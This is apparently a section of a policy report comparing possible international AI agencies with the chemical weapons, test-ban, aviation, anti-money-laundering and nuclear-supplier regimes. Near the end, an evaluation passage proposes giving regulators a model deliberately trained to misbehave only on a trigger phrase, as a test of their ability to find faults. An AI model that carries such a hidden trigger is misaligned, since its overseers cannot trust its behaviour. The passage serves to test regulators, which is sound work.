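The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) each exist mainly to carry out one ban, a narrower job than that of the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it. An AI agency of this kind would check that nobody breaks one ban, such as a ban on training models above an agreed limit, and leave the rest of AI to national regulators.

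### How the chemical weapons ban works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as industry or medicine and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It does not rely on a list of chemicals, so it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

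Inspectors can't search for every toxic chemical, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, that determine what states must declare. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) explains how they work. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use, and a state must declare production above 100 grams a year. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry uses them in modest amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals are ordinary industrial products that could also serve as weapons, and a state must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year. States also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could quickly switch to making weapons.

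The treaty's lists of chemicals can lag behind its general ban. In 2018 attackers in Britain used a Novichok nerve agent, which the general purpose criterion already banned. Yet no state had to declare Novichoks until an amendment to Schedule 1 took effect in 2020.

Each member's national authority collects figures from chemical companies and declares them to the OPCW. The OPCW's inspectors, about 100 in all, then visit plants to check that the declarations are complete and accurate. In *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the OPCW describes these routine inspections as cooperative.

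### Challenge inspection

An OPCW member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection of any site on that state's territory, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it. The test-ban treaty has a weaker rule, since an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of 51 council members. The OPCW's rule would suit an AI agency better than the test-ban treaty's rule or the vetoes in the MIRI draft, because a government on the council could not block an inspection of its own data centers without the support of most other members.

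No state had requested a challenge inspection when Bertha wrote in 2021, and no later request appears to have become public. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection. A government requesting one must submit evidence, which may expose its spies. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say they have cleared it. Bertha adds that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more attention the first case will attract and the more damage an unclear result would do. The Arms Control Association (2021), an American nonprofit, urged members to set a precedent by using the procedure.

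An AI agency could avoid this problem by making short-notice searches routine from its first year and choosing some sites at random, so that a search would not amount to an accusation.

Speed is a harder problem. The convention lets a government keep inspectors out of a suspected site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent can survive that long, but a company can delete a model's weights or send them elsewhere in much less time. Challenge inspections would therefore work only if data centers already kept records that nobody could alter undetected.

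### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would learn their production methods. The convention therefore allows managed access, in which the host limits what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they were sent to answer. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, and have inspectors enter only some of the buildings, which they pick at random. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item does not violate the convention.

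At an AI data center, managed access could work like this:

1. The company covers screens and replaces its customers' names with codes.
2. Inspectors choose which racks and which days of the computing log to check.
3. A program that both sides have examined searches the full log inside the building. It reports only whether any job, or group of related jobs, exceeded the limit.
4. If the program finds a suspicious job, one or two inspectors see its details under a duty of secrecy.
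5. If inspectors need to test a model, they run agreed tests on the company's machines and take away the scores but not the weights.

In the last step, the company could present a harmless model in place of the real one. To prevent this, the inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the model the company runs for customers. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This check would not help with a model that the company doesn't offer to customers.

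Managed access also helps a host that is cheating, because it can cover up a violation as easily as a trade secret. The arrangement depends on the inspectors' right to choose where to look and the host's duty to explain whatever it hides.

### The destruction of stockpiles, and Syria

Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of them Russian or American. The last of these were destroyed under OPCW supervision in July 2023, according to EUNPDC, a network of European research institutes. The work finished after the treaty's final deadline of 2012 and covered only the weapons that states declared, but it is still a remarkable record.

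Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but its government went on using chemical weapons. In April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on an apartment building in Douma, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500 (Greengarden 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). OPCW investigators later identified the gas as chlorine, which is not on any of the convention's three schedules of controlled chemicals.

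At first, the OPCW could establish that a chemical attack had happened but could not name the attacker. A joint team with the UN could name attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018, OPCW members voted to give that job to the organization's own staff. In 2020, the staff found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

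The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did little to change the government's behavior. Progress came only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, as Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*. By September, Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). The OPCW lacks a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of missing American payments, and may have to pause this work as a result, as Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

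The power to name violators is worth writing into an AI agency's founding treaty, although naming Syria did not stop its violations. OPCW members had to add this power during a crisis, against Russian opposition.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The 1996 test-ban treaty, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". To detect violations, the CTBTO is building 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations measure shocks in the ground, and others detect explosions in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. Still others collect radioactive particles and gases, which help distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast.

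The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, or 91 percent of the planned total. The stations send measurements to Vienna, where staff analyze them and pass the data and results to every state that has signed the treaty. Those governments then judge for themselves whether a state has broken the ban. The network detected all six North Korean tests, the only known nuclear explosions this century.

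The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is therefore not in force, although 179 states had ratified it by September 2026, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

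The network works even though the treaty is not in force. The treaty requires the monitoring system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build and test it. The commission operates the stations provisionally, under arrangements with the host states. Governments that have not ratified the treaty still take part, including China, where the CTBTO certified a new station in 2025. Participation also has everyday benefits, such as the agreements that let 22 states use the data for tsunami warnings.

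On-site inspections can't begin until the test ban treaty is in force. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests in late 2025, and that both deny it. The sensors could miss a very small explosion, and no state can yet demand an inspection that might settle whether one took place.

### What an AI ban would have to say

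Whether a country has set off a nuclear explosion is a yes-or-no question, even if the evidence is sometimes unclear. "No party shall build dangerous AI" would give inspectors no such question. A prohibition they could check might read as follows, with numbers that serve only as examples:

1. No party may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, including its armed forces.
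2. Every stage of training counts toward the limit, and so does the training of any earlier model whose weights the developer reuses.
3. The only exception is research that the council has approved, at a named site, with a fixed amount of compute and number of copies.
4. Each party declares every site with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and the operator keeps a log of all large jobs.
5. A party is in violation if inspectors find a forbidden run, or if it cannot explain gaps in its logs that are together large enough to hide one.

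The fifth clause matters most because, without it, a company could escape by losing its records. The limit would go out of date, like any compute threshold.

A ban on capabilities would go out of date more slowly. It could combine a general rule with schedules, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The general rule would forbid anyone to develop or keep an AI system capable of mass harm, unless the system had a permitted purpose and its safeguards and number of copies fit that purpose. The schedules would list what developers must test for and declare. The table gives an example.

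| Schedule | What it might contain | Permitted use | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Models that someone has trained to spread to other computers without permission, or to design weapons that could kill large numbers of people | Defensive research at a few approved laboratories | Declare every model and open each laboratory to regular inspection |
| 2: useful but dangerous | Models that can break into well-defended networks unaided, or guide a novice through making a pathogen | Work by identified users, with the weights under guard | Declare test results and accept inspection of security |
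| 3: in wide commercial use | General-purpose models from the largest developers, and systems that automate AI research | Any lawful use | Declare compute and test results, with occasional inspection |

Schedule 2 is the hardest to write. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 would arguably belong in it, so the rule would apply to existing models from the start. Developers want such hacking capabilities because they also help find and fix security flaws, so a complete ban would meet much more resistance than a ban on the models in Schedule 1.

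Because tests can't prove that a model lacks a capability, the ban should also forbid acts that leave records, such as training a model on examples of self-copying. Inspectors could not enforce a ban on possessing a model whose weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free tools let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, outside the cloud services where monitoring is possible.

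### Why a safety standard is different

A safety standard might require a developer to reduce the risk of theft or misuse to an acceptable level. Inspectors would have to judge whether the precautions were good enough, and two competent inspectors could disagree. Some requirements allow a yes-or-no check, such as whether the developer ran a required test before release, but a developer can meet all of these and still have an unsafe model.

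An agency that enforces a ban needs investigators who can establish facts and a council that can act on a violation. If the agency oversees a standard instead, it needs experts who keep working with developers and ask for improvements, and it may respond to a shortcoming with advice before any penalty. Bans are not always clear-cut, because the general purpose criterion depends on the owner's intentions. The OPCW therefore bases routine inspections on lists and quantities of chemicals, and leaves disputes about purpose to its political bodies.

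### Monitoring before a ban

The obvious objection to an AI agency of this kind is that it would have no ban to carry out, since no worldwide treaty forbids any AI capability or any size of training run. The chemical convention built on a 1925 ban on using chemical weapons, and governments had discussed a complete nuclear test ban for decades before the 1996 treaty, but AI has no comparable history.

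Supporters can reply that the CTBTO has monitored nuclear testing for almost three decades without a treaty in force. An AI network could start with information that already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the use of cloud companies' billing records as possible now, since they show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But these records miss companies that own their chips and customers who divide a job among several providers. Nvidia's H100 chips also contain counters that track their operations, though Nvidia designed these to find faults, and a determined cheat could probably interfere with them.

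The CTBTO precedent only partly supports this reply. The CTBTO began with an agreed text that defined the forbidden act and listed the monitoring stations, and 71 states signed it on the first day. AI monitors would need at least an agreement on what to measure and who may see the results. Host countries would also have to accept more scrutiny of themselves, because a seismometer in China can record a test in North Korea, while a meter in an American data center mostly reveals what American companies are doing.

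Even so, starting early would let engineers find out which measurements cheats can fool before a treaty depended on them, and negotiators could use real figures to set a limit. If the talks on a ban failed, governments would still have a warning system. But they might settle for that system, as the nine missing states have done with the test ban, and never accept the inspections that would make a ban binding.

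## Certifying countries, as ICAO and the FATF do

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) examine the governments that supervise airlines and banks, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW send inspectors into power plants and chemical factories. ICAO and the FATF cannot punish a government that supervises badly, but other countries can keep out its airlines or treat its banks with suspicion. An AI agency of this kind would not need the right to enter data centers or a worldwide ban to enforce.

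### ICAO's standards and audits

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, ICAO's council adopts standards and recommended practices on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation. Members should try to follow the recommended practices and must apply the standards, but a government that cannot or will not meet a standard may keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference. This makes strict standards easier to adopt, because no government gives up control of its own law.

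Members must also recognize each other's certificates. A Kenyan airliner can land in Paris with Kenyan papers for the plane and crew, as long as Kenya's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. France therefore doesn't have to certify every foreign plane, but it has to trust the Kenyan authority.

ICAO checks whether that trust is justified. Since 1999 its auditors have examined each government's aviation authority, using hundreds of questions about its laws, inspectors and procedures. The score is the share of satisfactory answers, and anyone can compare countries in ICAO's *USOAP Results*. ICAO's *USOAP REPORT 2022 2024* gives an average of 68.67 percent for the audits of those years, and 56.05 percent for accident investigation. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, countries are weakest at fixing known problems,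 keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections. A new AI regulator would probably struggle with the same tasks, which take much longer than passing a law.

Scores can rise quickly. Nigeria's rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026 (Logistafrica's *Nigeria*). In the part of the audit that covers airports, Nigeria gave 53 unsatisfactory answers in 2023 (African Pilot, 2026), and its preliminary score then rose from 57.5 to 95.16 percent. Outsiders can't tell from the score alone how much of this came from safer airports and how much from better preparation for the audit.

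### Other countries impose the penalty

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities against ICAO's standards. If an authority falls short, the FAA can restrict that country's airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023. During the downgrade, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. Because the rating applies to the authority, these restrictions affected Mexican airlines regardless of their own safety records.

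China and the European Union have related policies. No council has to vote on such a penalty, and the country that imposes it protects its own passengers, so it has a reason to act even if no other country does. ICAO provides the common standard and helps countries meet it. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan raised a serious concern, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped ICAO's staff resolve it.

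Flying has become far safer under this system. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, but nobody knows exactly how much.

### An agency that certifies AI regulation

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the organization's minimum standards in law and be able to enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to those countries.

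The standards could take many forms. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each government would license:

- the development and release of models above a compute threshold, for example 10²⁴ FLOP
- companies that use more than a set amount of compute for training
- data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers and account for the chips they buy

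National regulators would do the licensing, so most company secrets would stay in the country. Trager and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because foreign inspectors who knew enough to judge a frontier model might also learn how to build one. But the organization would still need some secret knowledge to write good standards. To set a compute threshold, for instance, it would have to know how efficient training has become. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons for it, but rival governments probably wouldn't accept such a recommendation on trust.

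Trade sanctions often fail because each country wants the others to impose them while it keeps trading. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so members would enforce the rules by default and would need a joint decision to stop. However, governments would find this agreement harder to accept at the start, and if a country with a large market later left, the other members might drop the condition to keep trading with it.

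The import ban would be hard to apply as written. A carmaker in a certified country might buy software that a supplier wrote with the help of an uncertified model, and the code might not show it. Trager and colleagues accept that governments find software harder to control than physical goods. Banning the sale of access to uncertified models would be simpler, since a few developers and cloud companies provide most of that access, but it would not cover open-weight models that people download and run themselves.

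### One country's certification

Suppose that the United Arab Emirates, which has large data centers but imports its chips, applies for a certificate. It passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. The organization's assessors approve the law, but they refuse the certificate after visiting the regulator and finding that it employs six engineers, none of whom has tested a frontier model.

Engineers are scarce and expensive, so instead of hiring more, the government asks the organization to monitor Emirati companies on its behalf. Trager and colleagues propose this service for countries that lack the means to do it themselves. The organization's staff test the models and report what they find, while the government keeps the power to fine a company or withdraw its licence. The assessors return a year later and certify the country. Its data centers can now import chips from members, and its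 companies can sell AI services to them.

Two years later, a data center rents 5,000 chips to an unlicensed developer. The organization's staff report it, but the government does nothing, and the country loses its certificate. Chip deliveries stop, and companies in member countries must stop using Emirati models. The owners of half-built data centers have a strong reason to demand that the government act. But Emirati developers that followed every rule also lose their foreign customers, just as careful Mexican airlines suffered from the FAA's downgrade.

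### How the FATF evaluates and lists countries

The G7 created the FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Under its 40 recommendations, banks should, for example, identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and the authorities should be able to find out who really owns a company. The recommendations are not a treaty, but nearly every country has agreed to follow them, either as a member of the FATF or through one of nine regional bodies.

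In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They also visit the country to judge whether the laws achieve 11 outcomes in practice, such as the confiscation of criminals' money. FATF members discuss the report before publication. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve before the FATF considers listing it.

FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines and are under increased monitoring until they do. Grey-listing carries no formal sanctions. The black list names countries that have serious weaknesses and do not cooperate enough. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar it asks them only to require extra checks on business, according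 to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

To leave the grey list, a country must complete its action plan and then show visiting experts that the reforms are real. Monaco joined the list in June 2024. Two years later the FATF gave its reforms a preliminary pass but still required a visit, as Tanti reported in *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (2026). Monaco left the list on 30 October 2026 with Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had been on it for four years. These removals reduced the list from 22 countries to 18, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). Vietnam stayed on the list because deadlines for ten items in its plan had passed in May 2025. The FATF will consider further steps if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027.

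The FATF's lists came long after its recommendations. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, recount that in 1991 members could not even agree on a list of countries with good controls. In 2000 and 2001 they named 24 uncooperative countries and territories, but suspended that process after criticism from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The current system dates from 2010. An AI agency could also start with evaluations and add a list once members trusted the results.

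### How much grey-listing costs

Grey-listed countries tend to have weak institutions, which would put off investors even without a list. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to separate the effect of listing from that of weak institutions. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed.

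Many things affect capital flows, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, and Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables. They narrowed these down with lasso, a machine learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again for those that best predicted grey-listing. They then put both sets into an ordinary regression, so that the estimate would account for anything known to influence both inflows and grey-listing.

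Capital inflows fall by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP when a country joins the grey list, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. The estimate compares each quarter's inflows with that quarter's GDP. It runs from three quarters before the announcement, because investors may anticipate it, to three quarters after. The result depends heavily on the period chosen, falling to 4.8 percent with one quarter on each side and rising to 8.2 percent with four. A longer period may also pick up the effects of unrelated events. Only about 0.7 percent of the observations were of grey-listing.

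A newer paper, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), estimates a smaller drop in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a GDP of $25 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's estimate. Some of the gap comes from how the effect is defined, because Lagarda and Verastegui try to exclude what investors had already done during the evaluation.

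Collin, Cook and Soramäki studied data on international payments from 2004 to 2014 in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*. They found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, but saw no consistent change in the number sent. Kudrle studied 38 tax havens in 2009 and found little systematic effect on bank flows.

Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that the list drives investors away. They re-examined a 2019 study by Morse, who had found a drop of around 15 percent in bank inflows. Morse had data on 47 listed countries, but gaps in the control variables left only 10 in the analysis. When Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Including them all meant dropping the control variables, so this result isn't conclusive either.

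The evidence as a whole suggests that grey-listing does some harm, mostly in emerging and developing economies, and that 7.6 percent of GDP is near the top of the plausible range. Governments may change their laws because they fear the list, even if investors mostly ignore it. An AI agency could not count on the same fear at first, because its list would have no reputation.

### Where the system fails

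A country can adopt the right laws without changing much in practice. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but note that trends in money laundering are inherently hard to measure. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that being listed by the FATF can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF's latest round of evaluations gives more weight to whether laws work.

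Poor countries bear most of the cost. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the FATF has listed at some point. When it was written, 12 of the countries on the grey list were African, and only Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were in the Global North. The harm also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because foreign banks are slow to rebuild relationships they ended.

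Critics also accuse the FATF of favoring powerful or well-connected countries. ZNetwork's opinion piece *A western financial whip was just lifted from South Africa's back* calls the removal of the United Arab Emirates early and unjustified, but the piece is weak evidence by itself. The treatment of large countries is stronger evidence. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it stayed off the lists because one bad rating isn't enough to list a country. Members suspended Russia in 2023 but have not put it on the black list, although Ukraine has asked them to.

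An AI agency could reduce the harm to poor countries by applying its strictest tests only to countries with frontier developers or very large data centers. Countries that only use AI would need little more than a law against hosting unlicensed training. Favoritism is harder to prevent, because the members that decide whether to list a country are also affected by the decision.

### If the United States or China failed

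The table compares what four kinds of country would lose without a certificate, assuming most other countries were members and applied the trade restrictions.

| Country without a certificate | What it would lose | What members would lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign sales of its models | Many of the most capable models, and American chips if Washington retaliated |
| China | Foreign sales, and whatever advanced chips it can still buy | Chinese models and cloud services, though not open weights already downloaded |
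| A country with data centers but no chip industry | New chips and foreign customers | Some computing capacity |
| A country that mainly uses AI | New chips, and perhaps access to hosted models | Very little |

The threat works best on countries that develop little frontier AI. For most members, banning American models would hurt more than the risk that prompted the ban. Europe temporarily lost access to two Anthropic models because of a US export decision, which suggests that members depend on the United States more than it depends on them. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, but both rely on it for their defense.

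China would be a little easier to exclude, but other members would have little more influence over it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so members could threaten only to cut off the access that remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that export controls provide no way to check where chips go after the sale. China's large home market would also keep its developers in business.

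In their study of the FATF's grey list, Kida and Paetzold left out China because of its size and included very few rich countries, so their estimate doesn't show how a great power would respond to being listed. Altman's proposed forum would also rely on this kind of leverage, presumably over every country except the United States.

Suspending individual products, as aviation regulators do, seems more promising. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after a second one crashed in March 2019, and the European Union followed. The FAA, which had certified the plane, grounded it only after they did. The other countries stopped one product, at a cost they could bear, without declaring the whole American system unsafe or keeping out American airlines. AI regulators could likewise suspend a single model, as the European Commission already can, and an agency could help them by sharing test results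 quickly. This would put pressure on a developer that wanted to sell abroad, but not on one that kept its model for internal research.

The United States and China might still accept evaluations if each wanted to know how well the other regulates its developers. A review of a regulator is less intrusive than an inspection of a data center, so it could be an early step for the two countries. It would also be less informative, because a government could hide a project by not telling its own regulator about it.

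### What an evaluator of an AI regulator would measure

Evaluators would need evidence of what the regulator does as well as what the law allows. The table lists six possible measures and the main way a weak regulator could still score well on each.

| Measure | Evidence | How a weak regulator could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Whether it can demand access, impose fines and stop a release | It never uses its powers |
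| Staff | How many people can test a current frontier model | It borrows experts for the evaluation |
| Coverage | Share of large training runs it knew about in advance | Developers divide a run among several sites |
| Detection | Share of planted faults it finds in a test model | It practices for that kind of fault |
| Follow-up | Time from finding a problem to fixing it | It records only easy problems |
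| Incidents | Share of serious incidents it heard about from the developer first | Developers classify incidents as minor |

Assessing coverage would expose a weakness in existing regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that American, British and European rules have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none established an independent technical way to verify them. An evaluator could start by comparing those figures with chip sales and cloud companies' bills. A regulator that had never made such a comparison should get a low score, even if every figure was right.

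The planted-fault test would work like the exercises in which officials try to smuggle fake weapons through airport security. Evaluators would train a model to misbehave in some harmless way, but only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. They would give the regulator this model along with several normal ones and see whether its staff found the fault. This is probably the best single measure of competence, because good paperwork doesn't help a regulator pass. The evaluators would need to change the fault each time.

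People can check an aviation audit by comparing a country's score with its accident record. AI has too few recorded accidents for that, so the agency would not know for years whether it was asking the right questions. It should publish the answers to individual questions as well as the total score, so that researchers can later find out which answers predicted problems.

Military AI would largely escape evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense rules out of its survey because many governments do not publish them, and an outsider can't tell whether a rule is unpublished or doesn't exist. Evaluators would have the same problem, so a certificate could cover only a country's civilian regulation.

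The FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years, which would be far too slow for AI. The FATF has a quicker method for cryptocurrency. In October 2026 it decided to review only countries with significant crypto activity, and it will publish the first results in June 2027, according to *品傳媒*. It has not yet named the countries or said exactly how it will choose them. An AI agency could similarly conduct yearly evaluations of the few countries that host frontier developers and evaluate the rest much less often.

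## Supplier clubs and industry peer review

Governments and companies can also cooperate without a treaty or a large permanent staff. In a supplier club, the few countries that make a dangerous product agree on who may buy it. In industry peer review, companies examine one another's safety practices because an accident at one would hurt them all.

### How supplier clubs work

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to prevent a repeat. Their club, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, among them Russia and China.

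The members agree on two lists. The first covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment. Since 1992, members have been expected to sell these only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, or to the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. The second list covers ordinary industrial goods that can also help make bombs, such as precision machine tools.

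A German company that wants to export a listed machine tool applies to its own government for a licence. If Germany refuses, it notifies the other members, who should consult it before allowing their own companies to make the same sale. Otherwise the buyer could try one supplier after another. The rules are not legally binding, and members change them only by consensus.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, does similar work for conventional weapons and dual-use technology, including some chips and chipmaking tools. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, but they can't block one another's sales. Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was stricter, because each Western ally could veto the others' exports to the Soviet bloc.

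### What they achieved and where they stall

Since the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its rules in 1978, its members have rarely sold enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. The club also put pressure on India, whose reactors were running well below capacity by 2008, largely for lack of uranium. But a determined buyer could get around the group's lists of controlled goods. The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought unlisted parts from European companies and later had centrifuge components made in Malaysia, which was not a member.

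In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the safeguards rule, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. The United States wanted closer ties with India and pressed the members that objected until they gave way. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and to continue its moratorium on testing. Pakistan wanted the same treatment, and China kept building reactors in Pakistan despite the rule. Since 2016 China has blocked India's application to join the group. Because the group decides by consensus, any member can block a change, but a powerful member can persuade the others to grant an exception far more easily than a weak one can.

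Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many proposed updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists. In response, the United States and several allied members introduced similar national controls outside the arrangement in 2024, covering quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States also waived its licence requirement for some exports to countries with equivalent rules.

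### A club for AI chips

A chip club would need only five members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. South Korea makes most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Japan, like the Netherlands, supplies essential factory equipment. Part of this club already exists informally, since the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023 after talks with the United States. An informal club could also more easily include Taiwan, which most intergovernmental organizations exclude.

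Unlike an agency, a supplier club can refuse to sell chips before anyone builds the data center. It doesn't need the buyer's consent or a UN Security Council vote. It can also attach conditions to a sale, as nuclear suppliers do by requiring safeguards and as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would do for chips.

However, a supplier club can't see how buyers use the chips. Like Belfield's agreement, a club could help an agency inspect importing countries but would give the agency no leverage over the United States.

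The main objection to supplier clubs is that buyers have no say in the rules and a strong incentive to find substitutes. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of American models or had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Either explanation would be a problem for a supplier club, because the first means that the controls miss an important route to the frontier and the second that buyers can get around them.

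If buyers switch to chips from outside the club, its members lose their influence and their record of where the chips are. Members could slow this shift by guaranteeing supplies to every country that meets published conditions and by letting importers help set those conditions. If a club refuses to supply a country no matter what it promises, that country has no reason to accept inspection.

### How INPO made nuclear plants examine one another

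In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December because they feared that another accident anywhere in the country could end nuclear power, however well the others ran their plants. Joseph Rees used this idea for the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

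About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team includes engineers from other companies, who watch the operators at work and look for bad habits as well as broken equipment. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the report confidential so that staff will speak openly.

The ratings matter because chief executives learn at INPO's annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's, and the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

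The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backs up INPO with the power to fine a company or shut its plant. NRC staff can see INPO's findings. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep INPO reports from the public because the companies had supplied them voluntarily.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why peer pressure was not enough without the regulator. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but its owner did too little. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then knew enough about the company to press for changes at the top. It told the directors that senior management was at fault, and the chairman and president soon left.

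### How much of the improvement INPO can claim

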